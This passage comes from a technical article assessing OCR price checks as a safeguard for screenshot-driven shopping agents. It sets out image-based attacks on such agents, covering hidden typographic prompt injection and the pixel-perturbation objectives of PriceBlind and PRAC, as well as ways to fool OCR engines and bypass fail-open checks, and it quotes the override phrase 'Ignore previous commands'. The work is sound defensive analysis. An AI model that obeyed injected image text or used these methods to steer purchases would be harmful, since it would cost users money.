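# OCR checks as a defence for multimodal agents, and attacks on the OCR engine

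## How a shopping agent reads a price and what an OCR check adds

A multimodal agent is a program that carries out tasks on a computer or phone using a model that accepts both images and text. Many such agents take a screenshot of the screen, and the model returns the next click or keystroke. When agents are used for shopping, sellers have a motive to tamper with the images on a shop's pages, since a small change to a product photo might win a sale that the user never wanted. One proposed safeguard uses optical character recognition (OCR), which turns an image of text into characters. Before the agent may buy, a separate OCR engine reads the price on the screen, and ordinary code compares that price with the user's limit. The usual objection is that attackers can fool OCR engines as well.

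### From screenshot to click

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to buy a coffee machine under $50, a request close to an example in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (Qian and Kang, 2026). The agent's software takes a screenshot of the shop page and sends it to the model with the request. According to *Computer use*, Google's documentation for agents built on its Gemini models, the model then returns a proposed action, such as a click at a point on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, with a short reason for it. The developer's software converts the point into screen pixels, performs the click and sends back a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes much the same loop for Claude, with coordinates in screenshot pixels. *MolmoWeb* (2026) presents an open web agent that also receives its own past actions at each step and writes a brief thought before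 acting.

Qian and Kang list four steps for an agent told to buy the cheapest item in a picture: locate the items, read their prices, compare the numbers, and click on the lowest. A $50 limit changes the comparison slightly but not the sequence. Qian and Kang write that the agent reads the prices "via OCR", which can mislead, because many agents have no separate OCR engine. In those agents, the model does all four steps itself, and a programmer cannot easily inspect one step alone.

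The reason lies in how a picture enters the model. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on vision-language models, divides such a model into a visual encoder, a language model and a connection between them. In a common design, the encoder cuts the image into square patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and converts the pixel values of each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. Further layers mix information between the vectors, so that each one also reflects its patch's surroundings. The language model processes the resulting vectors, called visual tokens, alongside the words of the request. It then produces its output one token at a time, each with a probability that depends on the earlier tokens and on the image. A click can be produced the same way, as a few tokens that spell out two coordinates.

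Prices take up very little of a screenshot. According to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, Claude uses one visual token for each block of 28 by 28 pixels, so a screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels becomes 69 × 39 = 2,691 tokens on newer models. Older Claude models first shrink the same screenshot to 1456 by 819, and Anthropic warns that resizing can make text harder to read. OpenAI's models also divide images into patches, and the company's *Image input token and cost calculator* counts 1,024 of them for an image of 1024 by 1024 pixels. On a 28-pixel grid, a price tag 60 pixels wide and 20 high touches between three and eight patches, depending on its position, while the product photo next to it may cover a hundred.

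Training further ties reading the price to judging the product. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a model in which a small connecting network merges each two-by-two block of visual features into one visual token. The team first trained only this connector, partly on OCR data. It then trained the encoder, connector and language model jointly, and later added data on agent tasks. In such a model, the same network that recognises the digits also weighs them against the product's appearance, its position on the page and whatever else the screenshot contains, with no separate "price" variable to compare with 50. Changing the photo can therefore change which item the agent clicks, even if the price stays the same. The model may even write down the right price and still choose the wrong item. Qian and Kang designed the PriceBlind attack to exploit this weakness.

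Anthropic's *Browser use tool* lets Claude work with a page through its underlying structure as well as through screenshots. Text from that structure never passes through the visual encoder, so the OCR check matters most for agents that have only screenshots.

### Three kinds of attack through an image

Visible misleading text is the crudest method. A seller prints "Best Deal" or "Choose this product" across a photo, and the model may treat the words as a reason to pick the item or as an order. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for cases where an agent wrongly obeys an instruction it found in outside material. In *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, Seip and Hein (2026) tested "Choose this product" on four open-weight models in a mock shop that showed five products at a time. On average, the agents picked the labelled product in 35.5% of trials, compared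 with 20.7% with the original photo. The label made little difference on Kimi-VL because that model already tended to pick whichever product came first. Human shoppers would notice such a label at once, so Seip and Hein do not consider it a practical attack.

*AgentTypo* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a subtler attack that hides the words. The attack inserts a sentence into a product image, and a search program adjusts the sentence's position, size and colour. At each attempt, several image-describing models caption the picture. The program rewards captions that reproduce the sentence and penalises visible differences from the original photo, so it ends up with text that models pick up and people tend to overlook. The full system also rewrites the sentence based on earlier attempts. Against agents running OpenAI's GPT-4o, the image-only version reached the attacker's goal in 45%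 of tasks.

Pixel perturbations contain no text. The attacker computes a small change to every pixel of the photo that moves the model's output in the desired direction while a person sees little or no difference. The perturbation budget, written ε, caps the change to any one pixel value. With the common choice ε = 8/255, a colour value of 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 can become anything from 92 to 108. Seip and Hein's own attack, PRAC, targets attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs some parts of its input more heavily than others. For an output token t, let Ψ(t, P) be the attention on the patches of the target photo and Ψ(t, V) the attention on the whole screenshot. PRAC adjusts the pixels to maximise the average of log[Ψ(t, P) / Ψ(t, V)] over output tokens, positions in the grid and competing products. Under PRAC, agents in the same mock shop chose the target in 83.7%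 of trials.

An OCR engine would produce very different results on these attacks. In the product photo, it would easily find "Best Deal" and might or might not find the faint sentence. In a perturbed picture of a coffee machine, it would usually find nothing, because the picture contains no text. One kind of attack can't simply replace another. Li and colleagues report that an earlier perturbation attack, which had a 23% success rate against the GPT-4o agents, never made an agent report a particular wrong email address, a task that requires exact text.

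Which attacks someone could carry out depends on which pixels they control. A marketplace seller could use any of the three methods in its own product photos. Li and colleagues assume that the seller cannot alter other sellers' listings. Qian and Kang assume this too, and also that the seller cannot change the platform's code. If the platform prints the price beside the photo, the price is not part of the seller's image. An advertiser has similar freedom, but only inside its own banner. The page owner controls everything on the page, including the price and the code that displays it, and could write instructions directly into the HTML. Li and colleagues note that such instructions do not work on agents that rely on the rendered screenshot.

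### What an OCR engine does

*Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (Song and Shmatikov, 2018) explains the parts of an OCR engine, using the popular open-source engine Tesseract as an example. A text detector, which in Tesseract is a page-layout step, finds the regions that contain text. The engine cuts these regions into images of single lines and scales each line to a standard form. A recogniser then turns the line into characters. Older recognisers cut out and classified one character at a time. The newer Tesseract uses a neural network that takes in the whole line and produces, for every three pixels of width, a probability for each of 111 possible outputs. A decoder then searches for the most probable string.

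This last step has a quirk that bears on prices. The network produces more outputs than the line has characters, so it also has a "blank" symbol, and the decoder merges repeated characters before it deletes the blanks. The sequence $, 5, 0, 0 therefore comes out as $50. To produce $500 the network has to put a blank between the zeros: $, 5, 0, blank, 0. The probability of a string t for an image x is the sum, over every sequence a that collapses to t, of the product of the probabilities at each position:

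p(t | x) = Σₐ Πᵢ p(aᵢ | x)

A factor of ten in the price can hang on one blank.

### The check, step by step

Designs can differ, but an OCR check for the coffee machine needs roughly the following.

1. Intercept the purchase. In the loops that Google and Anthropic describe, the developer's software performs the clicks, so the check can sit between the proposal and the click. Claude may propose several actions at once, and Anthropic advises developers who want human confirmation to ask for it before each action runs, since one batch can complete a multistep task. The same caution applies to an OCR check.
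2. Take an image of the whole screen, or crop it to the chosen product. A crop leaves fewer wrong prices to confuse with the right one. If the agent's own coordinates determine the crop, however, the agent's mistakes come along with it.
3. Detect the text and recognise it, line by line.
4. Parse the currency and the number. "$1,299.00" and "1.299,00 €" use commas and points in opposite ways, and "$12 a month" is not a price of $12.
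5. Match a price to the item. A listing may display an old price, a new price and a delivery charge, with a neighbour's price close by. The product photo may itself contain the characters "$49", which an engine would read quite correctly.
6. Compare the number with the limit.
7. Allow the purchase, block it or ask the user. Google's safety system already sorts proposed actions into these three classes. The designer has to decide in advance what happens when the engine finds no price, or finds two.

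The comparison is simple arithmetic that an image cannot alter, but its result depends on the number the OCR engine supplies. With a $50 limit, if the engine drops the last digit of "$499", the check receives $49 and approves the purchase. If the engine misses the decimal point in "$49.99", the check receives $4,999 and blocks a purchase that is within the limit. Qian and Kang recommend that "non-neural symbolic modules" verify critical constraints before an agent acts. The comparison fits that description, but it relies on a modern text recogniser, which is a neural network.

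An OCR check also differs from an instruction filter, which looks for commands, although both may run OCR on the same screenshot. Google offers an optional scan that blocks execution when a screenshot contains hidden text such as "Ignore previous commands". Anthropic runs classifiers on screenshots that prompt Claude to check whether a suspicious instruction really came from the user. As the companies describe them, neither compares a price with a limit, and a perturbed photo beside a plainly printed "$499" contains no command for either to find. Google's policy on financial transactions comes closer because it can require confirmation at checkout, but it responds to the type of action and leaves the user to judge the price.

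### How experiments score attacks and defences

The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attacker gets the outcome they want. For Qian and Kang, that outcome is the agent selecting a particular expensive item against the user's instruction. The rate means little without the corresponding figure for unaltered images. In Seip and Hein's shop, any of the five products was an acceptable choice, so an agent would pick the target about one time in five without an attack, which is the baseline for the 83.7% success rate.

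Clean accuracy is the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly when nobody attacks. It should be read together with the attack success rate, because a check that blocked every purchase would reduce both to zero. A false alarm is a harmless page or purchase that the defence blocks. False alarms lower clean accuracy, but so do the agent's ordinary mistakes, so a drop in accuracy does not by itself show how many harmless purchases the check refused. The results also depend on how refusals are counted. Seip and Hein left out runs in which the model chose nothing or gave unusable output, usually under 2% of the total. This does little harm in a study of attacks, but in a study of a defence meant to make the agent stop, the same rule could discard the cases in which the defence worked.

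An untargeted attack on the OCR engine only makes it misread the text, while a targeted attack makes it output a string the attacker chose, such as "$49" for "$499". Targeted attacks are the greater concern if the check blocks unreadable prices, because an untargeted attack will then often just lose the seller a sale.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the goal. A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and can compute how each pixel affects the output; Song and Shmatikov assume this access to the entire OCR pipeline. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs, but may hope for transfer, where an attack computed on one model also works on another. Seip and Hein's results show that transfer can be uneven. Under one group of prompts, images computed on Qwen3-VL succeeded in 94.4% of trials on that model, 93.3% on PEARL, which other developers had derived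 from it, and 57.8% on Cosmos-Reason2, also derived from Qwen3-VL. When a single image was computed on three open models together, its success rate on two proprietary models, Gemini-2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-nano, stayed within a few percentage points of the rate without an attack.

A fixed attack is designed without regard to the defence, while an adaptive attack is designed to beat it. Seip and Hein found that JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, cut PRAC's success substantially. When they included the compression in computing the perturbation, they recovered much of the lost success. (Li and colleagues also call their attack adaptive, but they mean that it improves through feedback from earlier attempts.) For an OCR check, a fixed attack is a photo computed to fool only the agent. An adaptive attacker would look for an image, or a set of changes to the page, that misleads the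 agent and also passes the check with an acceptable price.

Qian and Kang describe relying on one model for both perception and reasoning as a single point of failure, which reading the price separately with an OCR engine would remove. They also concede that attackers can target the OCR engine instead, since it is also a model that can be fooled.

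## What reasoning alone shows about checking one screen with two readers

An attacker who fools only the OCR engine gains nothing, because the check acts only on purchases that the agent has already proposed. For an over-limit purchase to go through, the attack has to mislead the agent and the check has to pass:

P(loss) = P(agent misled) × P(check passes, given that the agent is misled)

The second factor is measured only over the trials in which the agent has already chosen wrongly. Take a hypothetical attack that misleads an agent in 80% of trials. If the check passes 10% of the resulting purchases, the loss rate is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Suppose the attacker can instead optimise one image against both models, so that the check passes 90% of those purchases. The loss rate becomes 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the check stops only one bad purchase in ten.

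The loss rate can never exceed the first factor, the attack's success rate against the agent. A check that can only veto purchases therefore does not add bad ones, however easy the OCR engine is to fool, unless the user drops other precautions because of it. The example also favours the attacker by keeping the first factor at 0.8. An image that must fool both models within one perturbation budget may fool the agent less often. If its success rate against the agent fell to 0.5, the loss rate would be 0.45.

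### Separate mistakes and joint mistakes

Comparing two readings is a sensible way to catch errors on ordinary images. *Consensus Entropy* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested 210 vision-language models on an OCR benchmark and found that correct readings resembled each other more than wrong ones did. A line of text usually has one right reading and many wrong ones, so two models that both misread it will tend to make different mistakes.

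It would be a mistake to conclude that the two error rates can simply be multiplied. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, work through the mathematics for pairs of intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for attacks. Let θA(x) be the probability that detector A misses a particular attack x, and θB(x) the same for detector B. Even if the two fail independently on each particular attack, their joint failure rate over a random mix of attacks is

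P(both fail) = QA × QB + cov(θA, θB)

where QA and QB are the average failure rates. The covariance is positive when the attacks that are hard for one detector tend to be hard for the other. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, likewise traces shared failures to the way a component's failure probability varies with its operating conditions.

The same arithmetic applies to two readers of a price. Suppose each reader errs on 1% of ordinary pages and on 30% of pages with faint grey print, which make up a tenth of the total. Each reader's average error rate is then 3.9%, and multiplying the two averages suggests that both err on 0.15% of pages. The true figure is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.91%, about six times as high.

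An attacker makes this worse by choosing the pages. A seller who notices that both readers tend to misread faint print can use it everywhere, which raises the joint error rate in the example to 9% without computing any changes to pixels. More generally, the attacker looks for the image x that maximises θA(x) × θB(x). Averages over ordinary pages put no useful limit on that maximum, so errors that are independent on ordinary pages may not be independent under attack.

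He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, showed how an attacker can search for such an image. Against a group of classifiers that vote on an image, they minimised a single quantity:

‖x′ − x‖² + c × Σⱼ J(Fⱼ(x′), y*)

Here x is the original image and x′ the altered one. J penalises each classifier Fⱼ for any answer other than the attacker's target y*, and c balances the penalties against the visible change. On handwritten digits, the attack succeeded on every test image, with 81% more distortion than a single classifier required. In a separate test on small colour photos, fooling three altered-image detectors at once took 60% more distortion than attacking the unprotected network, but the researchers still judged the change imperceptible. Images made to fool one of those detectors also fooled another in 18% to 96% of cases, depending on the pair.

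These attackers knew every weight, but a group of similar networks may still be vulnerable to attackers who don't. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a comparison of defences, reports that a method for making the members of a group more diverse gave no significant gain against such black-box attackers. In both studies, however, the networks processed the same small picture and did closely related jobs. An agent choosing a product and an OCR engine transcribing a price have less in common, so a joint attack on them may be considerably harder.

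Speech recognition is a closer parallel because its output is also text. In *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*, Zeng, Su and colleagues (2018) ran several recognisers on each recording and compared the transcripts. Their detector reached 99.88% accuracy because attacks on one recogniser failed on the others. In one test, attack audio stopped working on its target recogniser after the researchers changed a single setting. They expected that attacks would eventually transfer between recognisers, and they also trained the detector on simulated attacks that fooled some recognisers but not all.

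*Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) later described such attacks, with each recording optimised on several recognisers of different designs. The recordings succeeded every time on four online services and 16 open-source systems, although the team did not query these targets while computing them. The earlier detector had relied mainly on attacks transferring poorly between recognisers. These recordings transferred well, though the team did not test them against that detector. The method starts from a quiet recording of the wanted command. A rough equivalent on a shop page would be a faint "$49" laid over a picture, which both the agent and the OCR engine might read.

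### Whose pixels the check reads

A joint attack requires the attacker to control something that both readers use. If the platform prints the price beside the seller's photo and the check reads only that label, no change to the photo can alter the check's input. The OCR engine will therefore misread the label only as often as it would without the attack, even if the seller's perturbation works perfectly against the agent and the engine is very easy to attack.

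This depends on the software cropping the label by some means that the photo cannot influence, such as a known page template rather than the agent's own coordinates. If the engine processes the whole screenshot, its text detector also processes the photo, and a perturbation there might change which regions it finds. The seller also still chooses the price that the platform prints, and over many listings could keep the prices that a particular engine tends to misread.

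A simpler trick for the seller is to put a second price in the photo. Text appears on product photos often enough that *Text-Guided Visual Representation Learning for Robust Multimodal E-Commerce Recommendation* (2026) describes cropping as a common remedy for corner badges and banner-like decorations. The paper's simplest crops keep a central square whose sides are 80% or 90% of the photo's shorter side. These crops would remove many corner badges but leave a "$49" in the middle.

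Marketplace rules offer some protection. Google's *Image link [image_link]* bars added text about prices or discounts from main product images and says violations lead to disapproval. According to Google's *Allow Merchant Center to improve your product images*, an optional setting tries to erase detected text but may not fix every image. Amazon's *Image guidelines for clothing* prohibits text in main images. Its list of prohibitions covering both main and alternate images does not mention text, although an example lower on the page treats text over a product as unacceptable without specifying which images. An OCR check should probably not rely on these rules. If the software has the location of each photo, it can blank out the photos before reading the page.

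Advertisers, page owners and suppliers who send invoices as images control the characters in the prices they show. Any of them could perturb the digits to mislead the recogniser, an attack that has often succeeded when the attacker knew the recogniser's weights. Writing the amount twice, as on a bank cheque, forces the attacker to make the two readings agree, though one person may control both.

A dishonest page owner can get past the check without attacking the OCR engine. The page can show "$49" and submit a charge of $499. The engine correctly reads $49, which is within the limit, so the check passes. Better OCR cannot prevent this, because the displayed price is false.

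### Where the check can fail

Even when the page is accurate, a wrong number can enter the check at several steps. Some of these failures require an attack on a model, but others can be caused by accurate text in a misleading place.

| Step | What can go wrong | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing | A decimal point or thin stroke disappears, or a digit changes shape | Small print; an attacker who controls the price pixels could also exploit the resizing method |
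| Text detector | The price, or part of it, goes unnoticed | Faint or decorative print; hiding a price that people can easily read usually takes an attack on the model |
| Recogniser | "$499" becomes "$49" | An occasional ordinary error; producing it reliably from clear print takes an attack on the model |
| Parser | A crossed-out, per-unit or monthly price becomes the total | Honest text |
| Matcher | A neighbour's price becomes the product's price | Honest text and an awkward layout |

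The parser and the matcher can both fail after the OCR engine has read every character correctly. A phone offered at "$49 a month for 12 months" costs $588, but a badly written parser will report $49. Using a different OCR engine, or even a perfect one, would not prevent this mistake, and the seller can cause it without knowing which engine the check uses.

Some of these errors only cause false alarms. A crossed-out price is usually higher than the current one, so a parser that picks it up will tend to block a legitimate purchase. A per-unit price is usually lower than the total, so a parser that picks it up can let an expensive purchase through. A neighbouring product's price can be higher or lower, so picking it up can cause either error.

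Matching can also make the check repeat the agent's mistake. Qian and Kang inspected the agents' written reasoning in a set of successful attacks and found that in 25% of cases the agent gave the target item a neighbouring item's price. Written reasoning is not direct evidence of what happened inside the model, but these cases illustrate the risk. If the check lets the agent choose which price belongs to the product, the agent may choose the neighbouring item's $49. The OCR engine then reads $49 correctly and the purchase passes without any attack on the engine.

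Resizing may give the two readers different pictures. The agent's model may get a reduced screenshot while the check starts from the original. Some resizing methods compute each new pixel from only a few old ones, so an attacker who controls the price label and knows the method could, in principle, set those few pixels to make another digit appear in the smaller image. Reading the label at full size avoids one reduction, but the OCR engine still rescales each line.

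### Which misreadings help the attacker

With a $50 limit and a true price of $499, most accidental misreadings would not help the seller. None of the 27 ways to replace one digit gives a price below $50, since the lowest result is $099, or $99. But dropping either 9 gives $49, and a stray decimal point can give $49.9 or $4.99. For a true price of $69, five of the 18 possible replacements fall below the limit: $09, $19, $29, $39 and $49.

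An attacker who wants a bad purchase therefore needs a targeted misreading, in which the price is read as a lower, believable number. Song and Shmatikov point out that a targeted attack on a text recogniser must get the length of the string and every character right. The price attacker has a little more freedom, because $39 or $45 would work as well as $49. A designer can reduce that freedom by flagging implausibly low prices, such as $4.99 for a coffee machine, but this would also flag some genuine bargains.

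This difficulty disappears if the check lets unread prices through. Security engineers call a check fail-closed if it stops the action when it cannot decide, and fail-open if it lets the action continue. For the two designs, the chance that an over-limit purchase passes is:

Fail-closed: P(reads a price within the limit)

Fail-open: P(reads a price within the limit) + P(reads no price)

Suppose crude noise over a $499 label makes the engine read a price within the limit 2% of the time, no price 58% of the time, and a price over the limit the other 40%. The fail-closed check passes 2% of these purchases, and the fail-open check passes 60% because it also accepts those with no price. Song and Shmatikov found that Tesseract outputs nothing when a perturbation is too large, so an untargeted attack too crude to produce "$49" could still defeat a fail-open check.

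A fail-open design, which lets a purchase proceed when the OCR engine finds no price, avoids interrupting users each time the engine misses a price on a harmless page. But it also lets an attacker bypass the check simply by making the engine miss the price, so it seems a poor choice for purchases that cannot be reversed.

A similar choice arises when one screen shows several prices. If the check passes whenever it finds a price within the limit, a "$49" in the seller's photo is enough to pass it. If any price over the limit blocks the purchase, one expensive item can stop every cheap purchase on the page. Under either rule, the check still needs to match the price to the product.

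### What to do when the readers disagree

Suppose the agent proposes a purchase and the OCR engine reads a price over the limit. The software can block the purchase, ask the user, or accept the OCR reading and continue with that price.

Blocking keeps the multiplication in the loss formula, since the agent and the check must both fail before money is lost. But it also helps an attacker who only wants to stop a rival's sale, because either steering the agent away from the rival or making the check refuse is enough. If, hypothetically, the first happens with probability 0.2 and the second, independently, with probability 0.1, the rival loses the sale with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

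Even if the attacker can't change the rival's photo or price label, a large "$999" in the attacker's own adjacent photo could trigger a block if the matcher assigns that price to the rival's $45 machine. An agent that responds to a block by trying the next product might then buy from the attacker.

Asking the user limits this damage, because a person can see that the machine costs $45 and approve it. The question should show the relevant part of the screen next to the number the engine read, so that the user can compare them. Pixel changes too small to see should not fool the user. But the software asks only when it detects a problem, so the user is never asked about an undetected misreading of "$499" as "$49".

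Users who are questioned too often may start approving purchases without looking. Suppose attackers target ten of 1,000 attempted purchases, with the agent and check rates of 0.8 and 0.1 used earlier. The check catches about seven bad purchases. If it also raises a false alarm on 5% of the 990 harmless attempts, it asks about 50 unnecessary questions, and only about one question in eight concerns a real attack. Littlewood and Strigini likewise note that adding another intrusion detector can only increase what the set catches, but also brings more false alarms and running costs.

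Trusting the OCR reading is safe only if the reading can do no more than veto a purchase, which has the same result as blocking. If the OCR number instead replaces the agent's own reading, the agent might reject a machine at $499, receive a false OCR price of $49, and then buy it. The attacker then needs to mislead only the OCR engine, which becomes the new single point of failure.

### The missing rates

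This reasoning cannot establish how often a real engine misses a price, how many harmless purchases a check would stop, or how hard it is to find one image that defeats both readers. Measuring each reader separately does not settle the last question either. If an attack misleads an agent on 80% of a set of images, and 90% of the same images pass the check, then between 70% and 80% of the images do both. If the two measurements come from different images, the overlap could be zero, because a photo that misleads the agent may leave the price reading unchanged.

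The rates also need to be measured separately for each category of attack, as Littlewood and Strigini recommend for detectors. For an OCR check, it is useful to divide attacks by what the attacker controls: the product photo, a banner or invoice, or the whole page. An average across all of these would be hard to apply to any one of them.

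## Experiments with a price check on shopping agents

Qian and Kang measured how often PriceBlind misled shopping agents with and without a verification step before the purchase. Their study gives rough values for some of the rates that an OCR check depends on, but they barely describe the verification step.

### How PriceBlind alters a photo

The attacker is a merchant who can change only its own product photo. Qian and Kang also assume that the merchant has the screenshot the agent will process, or knows the page template well enough to predict where the product will appear. PriceBlind needs this because it computes the photo to trigger a click at particular coordinates. A seller on a real marketplace uploads a photo once and cannot know where it will appear in search results. Qian and Kang acknowledge that their setting gives the attacker more power than an ordinary upload would, and call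 it a controlled benchmark.

The attack looks for a perturbation δ, with a budget of ε = 8/255, that minimises the sum of two losses:

L(δ) = L_action + λ × L_dec

The action loss is low when a model is likely to click on the target. The computation uses two open models, Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.6, each with a weight wₘ:

L_action = −Σₘ wₘ log Pₘ(target's coordinates | altered screenshot, instruction)

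The decoupling loss concerns the photo alone. Qian and Kang collected 500 pictures of goods costing less than $20, such as pens, plastic containers and cleaning supplies. They ran these through each model's visual encoder and averaged the resulting vectors into a "cheap" centre, cₘ. If eₘ is the vector for the original photo and e′ₘ the vector for the altered one, the loss is:

L_dec = Σₘ [1 − cos(e′ₘ, cₘ) + β × cos(e′ₘ, eₘ)]

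The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so the loss falls as the photo's vector moves towards the cheap goods and away from its starting point. With β = 0.5, moving towards the cheap goods counts twice as much as moving away from the starting point.

The program takes 50 small steps and randomly resizes the screenshot between them, so that the result does not depend on one exact alignment of pixels. Each photo takes about 45 seconds on a single A100 graphics processor, a trivial amount of computing time for a seller. On one agent, attacks using only the action loss succeeded in 45% of scenarios and those using only the decoupling loss in 39%, while attacks using both succeeded in 82%. Neither loss changes the printed price, so an OCR engine can still read it.

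### Results without a defence

Qian and Kang's benchmark, E-ShopBench, has 200 scenarios, 80 based on Amazon and 60 each on eBay and Taobao. Each pairs an item priced between $10 and $50 with one priced between $200 and $2,000. The user asks for the cheapest item, and the attack succeeds if the agent selects the expensive one.

PriceBlind succeeded in 82% of scenarios against Mobile-Agent-v2, which ran on Qwen-VL-Chat, and in 79% against AppAgent, which ran on LLaVA-1.6. With unaltered photos, both agents chose the expensive item in only 4% of scenarios. Random noise of the same size raised the rate for Mobile-Agent-v2 only to 7%, so the perturbation's direction matters far more than its size. A "Best Deal" label raised the rate to 32% and a fake pop-up raised it to 45%. However, these are white-box results, since the attack used the models the agents ran on.

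The same images also worked on commercial models whose weights Qian and Kang did not have. The success rate was 41% on GPT-4o, 39% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 35% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 2% on each without an attack. Images computed on Qwen-VL alone succeeded only 13% of the time on GPT-4o. Adding LLaVA-1.6 produced most of the improvement, and adding two more models raised the rate only to 45%.

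In this test, each commercial model received one screenshot and returned one click. It could not open the product page, see the price again or change its choice at the checkout. The three versions also date from mid-2024, and their makers have since replaced them several times. The rates may be quite different for the models that agents use now.

A supplementary test varied the user's request. PriceBlind succeeded in about 68% of cases when the user asked for an item "strictly under $50", 91% when the user wanted something "budget-friendly", and 95% when the user wanted the best deal as soon as possible. Qian and Kang warn against comparing these figures directly with the main results. Still, the pattern is a problem for an OCR check because the two vaguer requests give it no number to enforce.

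"Buy the cheapest" contains no limit either. To enforce it, a check has to read every price on the page and find the lowest. If the engine reads and matches each price correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets every price right on 98% of two-item pages and 82% of 20-item pages.

The agents' written explanations give more reason to expect the check to work. In 45% of the successful attacks that Qian and Kang inspected, the agent mentioned the high price and chose the item anyway, in one case saying that a $499 product might be "a better-value package". In another 30%, the agent ignored the price. Ordinary code given the correct price would have refused both kinds of purchase. In the remaining 25%, the agent confused the item's price with a neighbouring item's, as described earlier.

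### Results with a defence

Qian and Kang then tested six defences on Mobile-Agent-v2. Robust-CLIP and AdPO are training methods meant to make a model less sensitive to perturbed images. Verify-then-Act checks the user's constraint before letting the agent act. The table's last two columns are not from the paper. They give the share of purchases attackers would have to target before each defence became worthwhile, under assumptions explained below.

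| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Break-even share, equal costs | Break-even share, wrong purchase costs 20 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 96% | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 72% | 94% | 17% | 1.0% |
| Blur | 68% | 92% | 22% | 1.4% |
| Robust-CLIP | 58% | 93% | 11% | 0.6% |
| AdPO | 53% | 95% | 3% | 0.2% |
| Verify-then-Act | 12% | 88% | 10% | 0.6% |
| Verify-then-Act with Robust-CLIP | 9% | 87% | 11% | 0.6% |

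Verify-then-Act made by far the largest difference. If it only vetoed purchases, it let through about 0.12 / 0.82 = 15% of those on which the agent had been misled. This is the second factor in the earlier formula for the loss rate. The figure applies only to a fixed attack, because Qian and Kang computed the photos to fool the agent, not the verifier.

The fall from 82% is far too large for chance to explain, but the benefit of adding Robust-CLIP is much less certain. With 200 scenarios, 12% means 24 successful attacks and 9% means 18. The 95% Wilson confidence intervals run from about 8% to 17% and from about 6% to 14%. They mostly overlap, so the data do not establish that the combination is better. Both versions faced the same scenarios, so a paired comparison might be more precise, but it would require the individual outcomes, which the paper does not give.

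### When the check is worth its cost

Verify-then-Act also lowered clean accuracy from 96% to 88%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often attacks occur and on what each kind of mistake costs. Let q be the share of purchases that attackers target, g the fall in attack success, and c the fall in clean accuracy. Let r be the cost of a wrong purchase divided by the cost of blocking a good one. The defence breaks even when q × g × r = (1 − q) × c, which gives:

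q = c / (c + g × r)

For Verify-then-Act, g is 0.70 and c is 0.08. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the check does more good than harm once attackers target more than 0.08 / 0.78, or about 10%, of purchases. If a wrong purchase is 20 times as bad, that share falls to 0.08 / 14.08, or about 0.6%. A high ratio seems reasonable for this benchmark, where the wrong item costs at least $150 more than the right one and blocking a good purchase may waste only a minute of the user's time. Free returns would lower the ratio.

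The calculation assumes that the whole fall in clean accuracy comes from blocked good purchases, which the paper does not confirm. It also counts a blocked attack as no loss, although the user still ends up without a coffee machine. If that outcome is as bad as any other blocked purchase, the check is never worth using when r = 1, because blocking an attack only replaces one loss with an equal one. With r = 20, the answer is still about 0.6%.

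Sampling error matters more. If Qian and Kang measured clean accuracy on the same 200 scenarios, the 95% interval for the eight-point fall is about 3 to 13 points, which puts the break-even share for r = 20 between 0.2% and 0.9%. AdPO appears to break even at a lower share only because it lowered accuracy by a single point, or two scenarios, and it lets more than half of the attacks through. If the reported rates are accurate and r = 20, Verify-then-Act becomes the better of the two once attackers target more than about 0.8% of purchases.

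### A verifier that nobody attacked

The results table calls the verifier "Verify-then-Act (Hard)". Qian and Kang recommend symbolic modules in general, but they do not specify whether their verifier read the screenshot with an OCR engine, how it matched prices to products, or what it did when it found no price. The E-ShopBench pages also exist as XML layouts, and a program might take a price from this structured text without reading any pixels. If the verifier did that, the 12% is not evidence about OCR.

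The remaining failures are hard to explain. Every cheap item cost $50 or less, every expensive one cost $200 or more, and the attack did not alter the printed prices. A check that read the prices correctly should have caught almost all the bad purchases, yet 24 got through. The verifier may have matched prices to the wrong products, allowed purchases when it found no price, or relied on a model that made its own mistakes. Each of these problems would need a different fix, so a designer cannot safely take 12% as the expected performance of an OCR check.

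Qian and Kang conclude that a static defence is insufficient because attackers can attack the OCR engine itself. They report no experiment on this and cite none. The claim is plausible, but it does not fit easily with the attacker they assume, who controls a photo but not the platform's price label.

The same paper recommends separate OCR pipelines for decisions that depend on price, and human review when visual and textual evidence conflict. This is consistent with the warning, because a check that an expert could defeat may still stop most sellers, and the break-even calculation needs only a lower average success rate. But the warning does mean that 12% should not be treated as the rate against an attacker who knows about the check.

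Another preliminary test gave the agent text from the page's underlying structure. PriceBlind's success fell from 82% with screenshots alone to 52% when the agent had both sources, and to 13% when it had only the structure. The fall to 52% suggests that a correct price in text helps but does not fully protect the agent while the same model still processes the photo. A pixel perturbation cannot affect an agent that receives no pixels, so the remaining 13% presumably has some other cause, such as ordinary errors. Qian and Kang caution against reading much into those failures.

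### When the helper becomes the target

Experiments on a different kind of added model give more direct evidence that such models can be attacked. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2025) built VisualWebArena-Adv, a set of 200 attack tasks on a working classifieds site, shop and forum. An attacker with image access could change each pixel value in one picture by up to 16/256, and that picture took up less than 5% of the page.

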